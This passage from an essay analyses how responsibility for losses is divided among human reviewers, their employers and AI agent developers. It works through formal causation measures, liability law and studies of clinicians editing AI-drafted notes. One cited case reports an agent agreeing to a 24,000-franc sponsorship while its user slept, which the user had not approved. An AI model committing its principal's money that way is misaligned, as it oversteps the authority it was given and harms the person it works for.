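This misreads the conditions, which depend on what the reviewer could reasonably have done. If the link was one click away and she had 20 payments to release, she had the information, and ignoring it was her failure. The same goes for a clerk who ran out of time because she took a two-hour lunch. A clerk who knowingly releases 300 payments she can't check is a harder case. She has little control over any one of them, but she deserves some blame for not reporting the problem. She deserves less if her managers already knew or would have punished her for speaking up.

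The objection has more force against Tschider's statute, which would make "consumers, or individual AI users" liable for reckless or intentional behaviour but not for negligence. If that phrase includes employees, whom Tschider counts among the humans in the loop, a clerk who carelessly overlooked an obvious mismatch would owe nothing for the loss. Tschider could reply that an injured person has little to gain from suing a clerk, and that the clerk's employer can still discipline her and require an explanation. But the exemption treats a clerk with a clear screen and plenty of time the same as one with neither. Htin's approach separates them, because it compares the precaution each could have taken with the harm it would have prevented. It would also give the employer a reason to improve the screen, since reviewers would find it harder to justify skipping an easier check.

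## The view that responsibility should be divided by contribution

On the control view, the clerk's blame depends on what she was in a position to do. Supporters of a third view instead look for the part of the final action that caused the harm and hold whoever supplied it responsible. In the simplest version, the clerk would answer for the sum she entered, which was right, and her employer or the agent's developer would answer for the wrong account number she kept.

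Most people expect to answer for their own mistakes, not somebody else's. If the clerk types 440,000 by accident, it would be strange to blame the developer, and it can seem just as strange to blame the clerk for a number she never touched. Dividing responsibility also puts pressure on whoever can fix the fault. A developer who is liable for wrong account numbers has a reason to make the agent check them.

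But the division only works if someone can say who contributed what, and how much.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test raises a different kind of problem for each of the four places where the fault can lie.

The agent's proposal to pay the wrong bank account passes the test, because the money would have reached the supplier if the proposal had contained the right number. The clerk's failure to change the number also passes, because the money would have been safe if she had corrected it or rejected the payment. Her correction of the sum does not pass. The harm therefore had a cause on the clerk's side as well, even though the harmful part of the action came from the agent.

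When the clerk types 440,000, her slip is a cause of the harm. So is the agent's original error, because she would have left the field alone if the agent had proposed 44,000. Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, it also matters whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the first mistake careless. Proposing a wrong sum is careless because the company might pay it, and hardly because someone might mistype the correction.

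In the discount case, the payment would not have been 880 euros short if the clerk had left the date alone, or if the agent had proposed the full 44,000. Both contributions pass the test, even though the agent's amount was correct for the original date, because a contribution can be a cause without being a mistake.

Whether the clerk's correction caused the harm depends on how one describes the harm. Her correction was a cause of the second payment of 4,000 euros, because the agent found a difference only after she had lowered the sum, but it was not a cause of the company's 4,000-euro loss, because the company would have overpaid by the same amount had she approved the original 48,000. The agent's errors caused both the second payment and the loss.

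So the test can rule out some contributions as causes, such as the clerk's correction of the sum, but it provides no way to split a loss among those that remain.

### Degree of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to turn causation into a matter of degree. They give each cause a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

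Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this contribution alone. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the winner took all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Something that isn't a cause scores 0.

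In the case of the wrong bank account, k is 0 for both the agent and the clerk, because the account number the agent proposed and the clerk's failure to correct it are each decisive without any other change. Both score 1, so the formula does not divide responsibility between them.

Chockler and Halpern's definition does give fractions when two independent faults occur and either alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the bank returns any payment with an error in the account number or the payee's name. The agent leaves a digit out of the number, and the clerk updates the supplier's name and misspells it. The bank returns the payment, and the company owes a late fee of 500 euros. Under the but-for test, neither error counts as a cause, since correcting either one alone would not have avoided the fee. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each error becomes decisive after one change, which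 is correcting the other error, so k is 1 and each error scores 1/2.

It is tempting to read this as 250 euros each, but the scores aren't shares. The clerk also failed to notice the missing digit, and that omission scores 1/2 as well, which brings the total to 1.5. Chockler and Halpern themselves concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They suggest weighting contributions by size, so that someone who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch bears more responsibility for its collapse than someone who adds 100. But weights make no difference when k is 0, because the weighted formula then divides a contribution's weight by itself. (Their porch can bear 999 pounds, so it needed both loads to collapse, and by their own definition each person should score 1, not the 1/2 they report.)

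Their separate measure of blame is more useful here. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, one marksman causes the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A clerk who could have seen at a glance that the account number differed from the one on file ought to have thought fraud likely, so her degree of blame is high. If someone had altered the record so that the numbers matched, she would have had reason to see only a small chance of fraud, perhaps one in 1,000, and her degree of blame would be 0.001.

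### Shares that add up

Dividing a loss requires scores with a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result, to calculate them. With two parties, each party's score is the average of two measurements of how much its actual conduct raised the probability of harm compared with the best it could have done. One measurement assumes that the other party did its best, and the other assumes that it acted as it really did.

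In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the probability that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

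In the case of the wrong bank account, the method assigns half the responsibility to the agent and half to the clerk if a check by her would certainly have exposed the fraud. If even her best check would have caught it only 20% of the time (an invented figure), her share falls to 0.1 and the agent's rises to 0.9, or 4,400 and 39,600 euros. This quantifies the control view's idea that a reviewer with little chance of catching an error should bear little of the loss. But her share can never exceed one half, even if she ignored a red warning on the screen, because the method measures what she could have prevented, not how careless she was.

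Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. They compare the outcome with what a human working alone would have decided. If the human would have avoided the error, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism that decides which cases a human sees. This method suits the second payment of 4,000 euros, which escaped review because it was below the company's 5,000-euro threshold. It suits edited actions less well, because it holds the human responsible only for errors she would also have made alone. The clerk saw the agent's account number and kept it, but she might well have copied the right one from the invoice if she had started from a blank form.

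### The information measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else, which is how much of the final choice the machine's output leaves open. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. Where a person makes the final choice after seeing the machine's output, their formula is:

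human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action before one knows the output, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose an agent recommends paying half of all invoices and holding the other half, and a reviewer reverses 10% of the recommendations of each kind. Without knowing the recommendation, one faces an even choice, so H(Z) is one bit. With it, one can predict the outcome nine times in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is:

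H(Z | Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

The reviewer therefore scores 0.47. One who reverses 5% scores about 0.29.

The formula depends on how often she reverses the agent, but not on whether she is right. A reviewer who reverses exactly the 10% of recommendations that are wrong scores 0.47, and so does one who reverses 10% at random. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every invoice would score 1, the maximum. One who always reversed the agent would score 0, as would one who examined every invoice thoroughly and found the agent right each time.

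An experiment by the same researchers shows that this can happen with real people. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, with a red or green signal from a classification system to help them. Some students had a hard version of the task and a system that was much more accurate than they were. Their responsibility score would have been 12% if they had used the system as well as possible, but it was 46% because they gave the signal too little weight. They would have done better by simply following the signal, so their higher score came partly from mistakes.

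*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) recommends scoring people separately on cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong, because someone who resists all advice can score well when the advice is bad.

Douer and Meyer built their measure for people who design systems, and it averages over many decisions. They reject the 1/(1 + k) score for that purpose because it applies to a single known event after the fact. An investigator of the lost 44,000 euros needs to assess just such an event. The information measure could show that clerks at this company rarely influence which payments go out, which would support the case that they lack control, but it can't give a clerk's share of responsibility for one payment.

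### The responsibility tensor

The most ambitious of these proposals is from May 2026 and deals with AI agents specifically. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to calculate responsibility for a harm across everyone involved in building and running an agent. They first define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if one removed or neutralised that party's decisions. They then take foreseeability into account:

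party's share ∝ causal contribution × (1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, otherwise 0)

Any responsibility left after the parties receive their shares goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have closed the gap but failed to, so all the shares add up to 1.

The responsibility tensor is a three-way table of these judgements. Each entry gives one party's responsibility for one harm along one dimension. The paper describes eight dimensions, including law, professionalism and technical standards. A weighted average over the dimensions gives the party's overall share. The people deploying the agent are supposed to agree on the weights beforehand.

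The paper's example, which it calls a concrete incident, applies the tensor to a web-navigation task from WebArena, a benchmark for testing agents. Software that rated the agent's risk of failure flagged a badly aimed search query about a quarter of the way through the task and a detour to an outside search engine somewhat later. Hu and colleagues trace the query to the developer of the agent's search skill, who should have limited what it retrieved, and the detour to the platform operator, who should have restricted where the agent could go. They give the agent's developer some responsibility for not testing the combination, and the user almost none. They don't fill in the tensor's numbers. The monitor's warnings show only that certain behaviour tends to precede failure, and Hu and colleagues give no argument for their claim that a particular company should have prevented that behaviour.

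The paper's formula is also incomplete, because it sets the ratio between the parties' shares but not the amounts. If the clerk and the developer both contributed fully to the loss and could both have foreseen it, their shares must be equal. Half each would fit the definitions, but so would a quarter each with the other half left to institutions, because the paper defines the institutional share only as whatever remains.

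Foreseeability is also a yes-or-no condition in this formula, and everyone involved in paying invoices can foresee fraud, so it doesn't distinguish between them. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes a similar point about tort law. Being able to foresee harm in general helps to show that someone had a duty of care, but it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several people who all had one.

### Comparative fault

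Courts have long divided losses without any of these formulas. Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for a harm. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies the doctrine to AI, cites the two factors in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law: the nature of each party's conduct and its causal relationship to the harm.

The formulas mostly leave out the first factor. Suppose the clerk's employer sues the agent's developer over the 44,000 euros, and their contract doesn't rule this out. The employer is responsible for the clerk's carelessness as well as its own. Both sides' conduct was necessary for the loss, but a jury could assign 70% of the responsibility to the developer if its screen hid the account number, or 70% to the employer if the clerk ignored a clear warning. *Operational Agency* proposes judging the developer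 by what the AI system was like when it was released, and the user by how they acted given that. Under this approach, a published warning like Microsoft's that supplier matches can be wrong would count against a company that never checked them.

The table compares the methods on the wrong bank account.

| Method | Result for agent and clerk | Do the shares have a fixed total? | Does carelessness count? |
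|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | It gives no shares | No |
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 and 1 | No | Only in the separate measure of blame |
| Shapley value (Mu and Najib) | 1/2 and 1/2 if a check would have worked | Yes | No |
| Information measure (Douer and Meyer) | None for a single payment | It scores only the human | No |
| Responsibility tensor (Hu and colleagues) | Equal if both could foresee the loss | Yes, with a share for institutions | Only through foreseeability |
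| Comparative fault | Any split, with the agent's part falling on a person or company | Yes | Yes |

The flexibility of comparative fault makes outcomes harder to predict, and small differences in fault can change them greatly. In many US states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. Under that rule, an employer would recover 24,200 of its 44,000 euros if it bore 45% of the fault, but nothing if it bore 55%.

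A percentage of fault also doesn't always limit what a party has to pay. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under joint and several liability, a common rule in American law, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from one person if the other can't pay. The law can therefore treat a wrongdoer as half responsible relative to the other wrongdoer but fully liable to the victim.

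### Changed words and kept parts

Counting the differences between the proposal and the final action is simpler, but it is a poor guide to cause. The clerk changed one digit to turn 48,000 into 44,000, and one extra zero would result in an overpayment of 396,000 euros. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses a more refined measure, the proportion of the information in a text that the human's input accounts for. This gives less weight to predictable words, but a wrong digit can carry as much information as a right one.

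Counting words also misses influence on the ideas behind them. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central argument came from an AI system. The researchers used language models to analyse 638 conversations between people and chatbots, tracing each requirement for the work to whoever introduced or prompted it. The chatbots accounted for only 11–26% of how goals were shaped overall, but for more of the detailed requirements. When the researchers manually examined a small sample of requirements that users had introduced, 60% were reactions to something the chatbot had produced, such as a draft.

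A reviewer's edit is also a reaction to the agent's draft, so the changed part may not be purely the reviewer's. A bank employee who changes an agent's proposed interest rate from 9% to 8.9% types the new figure herself, but without the proposal she might have started from 6%. The data came from chat logs rather than edited tool calls, so the measured percentages may not carry over, but the direction of the influence probably does.

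The part the clerk kept is a problem for the opposite reason, because leaving something alone can be a decision. If she compared the account number with the one on file and decided to keep it, that judgement was hers even though she did not type the number. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, makes this argument about scientists who use AI to review papers. A criticism written by a model can properly become the reviewer's own if she has assessed it, agrees with it and can defend it. A record of who wrote what shows where the criticism came from, but not whether she adopted it.

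Supporters of division have to decide whether a reviewer contributes to a part of the agent's proposal by keeping it unchanged. If keeping a part never counted, she could avoid all responsibility by approving everything as proposed. If it always counted, she would share responsibility for every part of every action she released, including the parts she didn't change. The sensible answer is to count it when she had a duty to check that part and a fair chance of finding any error in it. But that answer comes from the control view, so contribution alone can't settle the reviewer's share.

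### Where the agent's share goes

Several of these methods assign a share to the agent itself, which can neither pay nor deserve blame. If an internal inquiry concludes that the agent was 50% responsible for the lost 44,000 euros and does not reassign that share, nobody is accountable for 22,000 euros of the loss.

Hu and colleagues deal with this by listing the party that developed, deployed or maintained each technical component. The list is easy to draw up if the company built its own agent, since the agent's share of responsibility then falls on the clerk's employer. When the company bought the agent, who bears that share may depend on where the false number came from. If the agent took it from a forged email, the developer has to explain why the agent accepted new bank details from an email at all. If someone tampered with the supplier record, the employer has to explain how that person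 gained access.

Software can help find the source. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the record of an agent's earlier steps to answer questions such as where the agent got a particular reservation number. It identified the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best general-purpose model tested. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look but too unreliable to decide who bears a loss, and the system works only if the company has kept the record.

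Even with a perfect trace, the parties could still dispute who is responsible. A developer could accept that its agent copied the number from a forged email but reply that the employer chose to connect the agent to an open inbox. Ye argues that tracing can supply evidence for such disputes but can't resolve them, because responsibility depends on what each party was obliged to do. Until the developer and employer settle the dispute, somebody has to bear the agent's share, and a supplier still waiting for its money can't tell which of them should.

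## The view that the organisation should answer first

Under a fourth view, the supplier would avoid that dispute. Its supporters separate the question of who must compensate the injured person from that of who was at fault. They would let the injured person claim the whole loss from the deployer or the developer, whatever the reviewer changed or kept. The clerk, her employer and the developer could settle their shares afterwards.

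In the payment example, ordinary contract law already gives the supplier roughly this. The company owes it 44,000 euros, and sending that sum to a fraudster doesn't normally settle the debt. The supplier can demand its money without knowing that an agent exists, let alone which fields a clerk edited. (A court might decide otherwise if the supplier's own carelessness had helped the fraudster.)

Getting the money is harder for people who have no such debt to enforce. Suppose the clerk works for a bookkeeping firm that pays its clients' bills from their bank accounts. One client has now lost the 44,000 euros, and its contract with the firm promises reasonable care but not a perfect result. To get its money back, the client has to show that somebody was at fault.

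### Why the victim should not have to find the culprit

The firm chose the agent and can see the clerk's screen, her workload and the agent's records, none of which the client can see. The client may not know that the firm uses an agent.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) bases an economic argument on this difference. He thinks liability should fall on people who can prevent harm, to give them a reason to prevent it. Victims who don't know that an AI system is involved can't take precautions against it, so leaving them with the loss doesn't help prevent harm. He concludes that they should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

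He would hold the developer and the deployer to different standards. The developer would be strictly liable, meaning that it pays even if it was careful. He makes one exception for harm that results from a deployer's free and informed choice, and another for systems that greatly benefit people other than their users, where compulsory insurance or public money could cover part of the loss. The deployer would pay only if it was at fault, but the better the developer had informed it, the more care it would have to take. For a simple, well-explained tool, the deployer's liability would be close to strict.

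Under this scheme, a bookkeeping firm would face a demanding standard if it knew its agent sometimes mismatched suppliers and had staff who could check. The exception for wider benefits would hardly help the developer, because the savings from a payment agent go mostly to the firm that uses it. But if the firm had been careful, it would still owe nothing, and the client would have to claim from the developer.

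### The clerk's negligence and the firm's own

Existing law gives the client two main ways to hold the firm liable. One is that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Releasing payments is the clerk's job, so the firm pays if she did it negligently. The client's claim doesn't depend on whether her mistake was in the part of the proposal she changed or the part she kept.

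*Acting with AI* describes a limit that American courts place on this rule. An employer remains liable when an employee strays slightly from her duties (a "detour"), but not when she abandons them for purposes of her own (a "frolic"). A clerk who corrects a sum badly is still doing her job. If she replaces the account number with her own, the firm has a better argument that it isn't liable, although some courts hold employers liable even for an employee's fraud.

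Employer's liability also fails if the clerk did nothing wrong, as when she makes the proper check against a supplier record that someone has altered. The client can't treat the agent as the careless employee either. Herbosch considers such comparisons misplaced because the law treats AI systems as tools. But a firm can't simply blame the software. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by arguing that it acted autonomously.

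The client could also sue the firm for its own negligence. Herbosch writes that a deployer must choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it diligently. The firm might have given one clerk 300 payments to release before the bank's cut-off, never trained her to recognise invoice fraud, or let a single person approve new bank details. Any of these could make the firm liable even if the clerk did her best.

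Herbosch also sees a good argument for asking slightly less of deployers who oversee repetitive work, because people can't stay attentive indefinitely and start to miss warnings when there are too many. This excuses the clerk more than her employer, because a firm can shorten shifts, reduce the number of warnings or hire a second reviewer. The deployer in some of Herbosch's examples is a single doctor, not a firm. If a firm knows that its clerks get tired and does nothing about it, their fatigue is evidence against the firm.

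Whichever route the client takes, it must show that the negligence made a difference. The firm may reply that the forged email would also have fooled a clerk working without an agent. Courts usually ask whether the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. If a proper check would have had only a 40% chance of stopping the payment (an invented figure), the client recovers nothing. In some medical cases, courts instead compensate patients for the chance they lost, and Herbosch sees benefits in wider use of this approach. Under it, the client would recover 40% of its loss, or 17,600 euros.

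### The developer's product

The client might also claim that the agent was a defective product. According to Herbosch, a wrong output isn't enough to show a defect in American law. The claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. A better interface for human oversight can count as such an alternative, so the client could point to a screen that shows the proposed account number beside the one on file. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

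Herbosch would go further and treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, like a badly cast part in a machine. Developers would then be liable for it even if they had been careful.

None of this helps much with a misdirected payment, because American product liability doesn't cover purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Negligence law sometimes restricts such claims too. This view would let the client choose between deployer and developer, but under present law the client can probably recover the 44,000 euros only from the bookkeeping firm.

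### Settling the shares afterwards

Once the firm has paid, it may want to recover some of the money from the developer. Two papers from 2026 suggest how to look for the fault.

*Acting with AI* starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. For Bratman, people act together when their plans fit together, each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does, and each adjusts to the other. The paper uses this account to identify the point at which a joint task departed from the plan the human had accepted, but it doesn't claim that AI systems have the intentions Bratman describes.

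In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had accepted the goal but not this way of reaching it. The paper compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for wrongs the contractor commits in carrying out the work. Responsibility would then tend to fall on whoever let the agent make such commitments without asking.

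The clerk's case is closer to another of the paper's categories, in which a person carries out what an AI system recommends. The paper compares this person to a professional who relies on a consultant. The professional must question the advice, but can do so only if the consultant is open about its sources and uncertainty. More of the loss should fall on the developer if its screen presented the account number as verified, and more on the firm if the screen marked the number as new and taken from an email.

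The paper turns these ideas into a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable records. Confirmation alone isn't enough, since the clerk in the edited payment example did confirm the payment. The paper acknowledges that its standard is untested and that users may get used to confirming without thinking.

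*Operational Agency* looks for evidence of human fault in how the AI system works. It treats the system's goals as evidence of its makers' intentions, what the system could predict as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. It then graphs the people, companies and AI systems involved, and rates each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it contributed to the harm.

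Suppose the developer had trained the payment agent to clear invoices as fast as possible, and the agent's log recorded a high fraud score for the new account that the clerk's screen didn't show. The developer could then hardly argue that fraud was unforeseeable, and would be strongly linked to the loss. If the agent had instead failed in a way that no reasonable developer could have predicted, and its safeguards were sound, there would be no fault under the paper's approach.

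The same paper discusses a case about software that scored rental applicants. The court refused to dismiss claims against a landlord, holding that landlords can't "outsource" their duties under housing discrimination law to a vendor. The bookkeeping firm likewise keeps its duties to its client when it buys an agent.

Both papers depend on records that the firm or the developer holds, so their methods suit a dispute between those two better than a client's first claim. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that finding the responsible party doesn't ensure payment. The paper considers strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund better suited to covering the loss if that party has no money.

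### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances must presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and that member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only about a third of member states had published draft bills by June.

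The directive wouldn't help the client recover its 44,000 euros. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, and certain damage to property or data, and like American law it excludes purely economic loss. It would matter if, for example, a hospital's agent proposed a prescription and a nurse corrected the dose but kept the wrong drug. An injured patient could claim from the developer if the agent was defective, and the nurse's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

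A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with losses like the client's because it would have made the causal link easier to prove in claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The client is left with national rules on contracts, negligence and employers, which Directive 2024/2853 doesn't replace.

The AI Act adds duties for deployers but doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and stop using it if it poses a serious risk. Most of these duties are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, now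 apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Ordinary deployers such as the bookkeeping firm must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. A firm that had the clerk work with the agent without any preparation would struggle to show that it had done this, and the client could cite the failure as evidence of negligence.

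### Editing an action and modifying the agent

European law can treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The clerk's edit is not such a modification, because it changed one payment and left the agent working as before.

Under Directive 2024/2853, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. A modification is substantial if product safety rules classify it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, it is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. The bookkeeping firm might make such a modification by retraining the model or removing a built-in check on new bank accounts.

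The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies such a system, puts its own name on it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a bank would take on these duties if it adapted an invoice agent to assess people's creditworthiness.

The distinction is less clear when the agent learns from edits. If a firm retrains the agent on thousands of its clerks' corrections, those edits together may change how the agent behaves. But if the developer built the agent to learn this way, the developer should have foreseen the change, and the firm has a good argument that it only used the product as intended.

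### When an edit breaks the chain of causation

A developer may argue, as Tesla has about its drivers, that the clerk's decision came between the developer's mistake and the harm, and so ended the developer's responsibility. Herbosch doubts that such arguments will often succeed in American law, which accepts that one party's negligence can enable another's. He also thinks they would give developers a reason to design systems that highlight the deployer's mistakes instead of preventing harm. Developers have a somewhat stronger argument in English law, because gross negligence by a later person can free an earlier one from liability.

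*Operational Agency* relies on the American rule that a later act doesn't break the chain of causation if it was a foreseeable result of the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. The rule applies easily to the false account number. Developers add human review because agents make mistakes, and they know that reviewers miss some of them, so they can predict that a reviewer will sometimes correct one field and overlook another.

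When the clerk types 440,000 instead of 44,000, the developer has a much better defence under the same rule, because her typing slip wasn't the risk created by proposing a wrong sum. The developer might still be at fault if its software let her send ten times the invoice total without a warning. It might also be at fault in the discount case, because a developer that lets reviewers move a payment date should expect them to do so, and could have made the software recalculate the discount.

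The chain breaks most clearly when the edit replaces the agent's error with an unrelated one. If the clerk had replaced the fraudster's account number with another wrong number from an old letter, the agent's number would not have affected where the money went. A reviewer who deliberately defeats a sound safeguard can also break the chain, though *Operational Agency* notes that developers must design against misuse they can reasonably foresee.

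### Contracts that move the loss

The contract between the firm and the developer may already set how they divide the cost. Suppose it limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, say 6,000 euros. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, the firm would bear 38,000 of the 44,000 euros. An indemnity clause could also require the firm to reimburse the developer for whatever it has to pay outsiders.

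Such clauses don't normally bind the client, who never agreed to them. Directive 2024/2853 also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract. But the final division of losses between the firm and the developer may reflect bargaining power more than fault. This is a weakness of deciding the shares later, because if developers can pass most losses back to their customers, they have less reason to fix the agent, even though the victims are paid.

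The firm might also try to recover the money from the clerk. Some legal systems restrict this. German courts, for example, don't make employees pay for slight negligence, and usually divide the loss between employer and employee when the negligence is ordinary.

### Whether reviewers would take less care

One objection is that the clerk will check less carefully if her employer pays for her mistakes. The Supreme Court similarly suggested that lawyers take more care if they can't share a penalty with their partners.

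The objection is weaker for employees. The clerk couldn't pay 44,000 euros, so personal liability would add little to the threat of losing her job, which remains. She still has to explain what she checked. Her employer now has a strong reason to improve the screen and test her work, for example by placing invoices with known errors among the real ones. Personal liability could also do harm. Herbosch warns against rules that lead people to put limiting their own liability ahead of doing the work well, and a frightened clerk might send back every payment that looked slightly unusual.

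A better version of the objection concerns the organisation. If an insurer covers the firm's losses at a flat price, the firm has little reason to spend money on better review. *Acting with AI* suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with good safeguards and more for agents without them. That would help, but the firm might still find it cheaper to dismiss a clerk after each loss than to hire a second one. The client would get its money back, but the clerk would still be in the moral crumple zone unless her employer had to judge her by what she could realistically have checked.

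## What an edit shows about how carefully the reviewer checked

An employer who wants to judge the clerk by what she could have checked must first find out what she did check, and often the only evidence is her edit. Supporters of full responsibility tend to treat the edit as a sign that she examined the payment, including the account number she left unchanged. Supporters of the control view think it proves only that she looked at the sum. People who divide responsibility by contribution also need to know what she checked, because any part she checked and decided to keep is partly her work.

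The most useful evidence comes from people who edit AI-written text, many of them doctors.

### How much doctors change

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the doctors edited 960 of these notes, the only ones for which the scribe's vendor could supply editing figures. The doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

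The doctor at 1.9% may not have checked less carefully than the one at 69.3%. The doctors rated 356 drafts for errors and found nothing of concern in 68% of them, so many unedited notes may have needed no edit. Heavy editing doesn't always mean that a draft was wrong, either. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with editing data. They probably rewrote correct text to suit their own style or specialty, although the two sets of notes may not have been the same.

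The vendor's measure also does not account for what the words mean. It is the number of words the doctor added, replaced or deleted, divided by the number of words in the final note. Deleting a wrong "not" from a 300-word note therefore counts as a change of about 0.3%, even though it reverses a finding. Adding 60 words of standard advice to a note of that length counts as about 17%.

Some of the drafts needed careful checking. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and invented statements in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. But Taylor and colleagues did not match these errors to the edits, so it is unclear whether the doctors who made the fewest changes also missed the most errors.

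Clinicians at another Californian hospital mostly edited facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. It groups the changes into 713 passages, each of which could fall under several headings. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to "500 mg". Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", a one-word edit that requires some thought about how certain the cause is.

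These edits are good evidence that the clinicians were reading for content. However, the sample included only notes that somebody had edited, and Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, so their results do not show how much the clinicians missed.

Surveys have a similar weakness. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among the users, 32% reported errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Some of that 16% may be inattentive, and a doctor who overlooks errors will report few of them. Others may have easier consultations, since users reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient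 had a complex history.

### Who removed the errors

More encouragingly, *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the person who signs a note removed that many errors, it would be reasonable to put a lot of trust in an action that a reviewer had edited and released.

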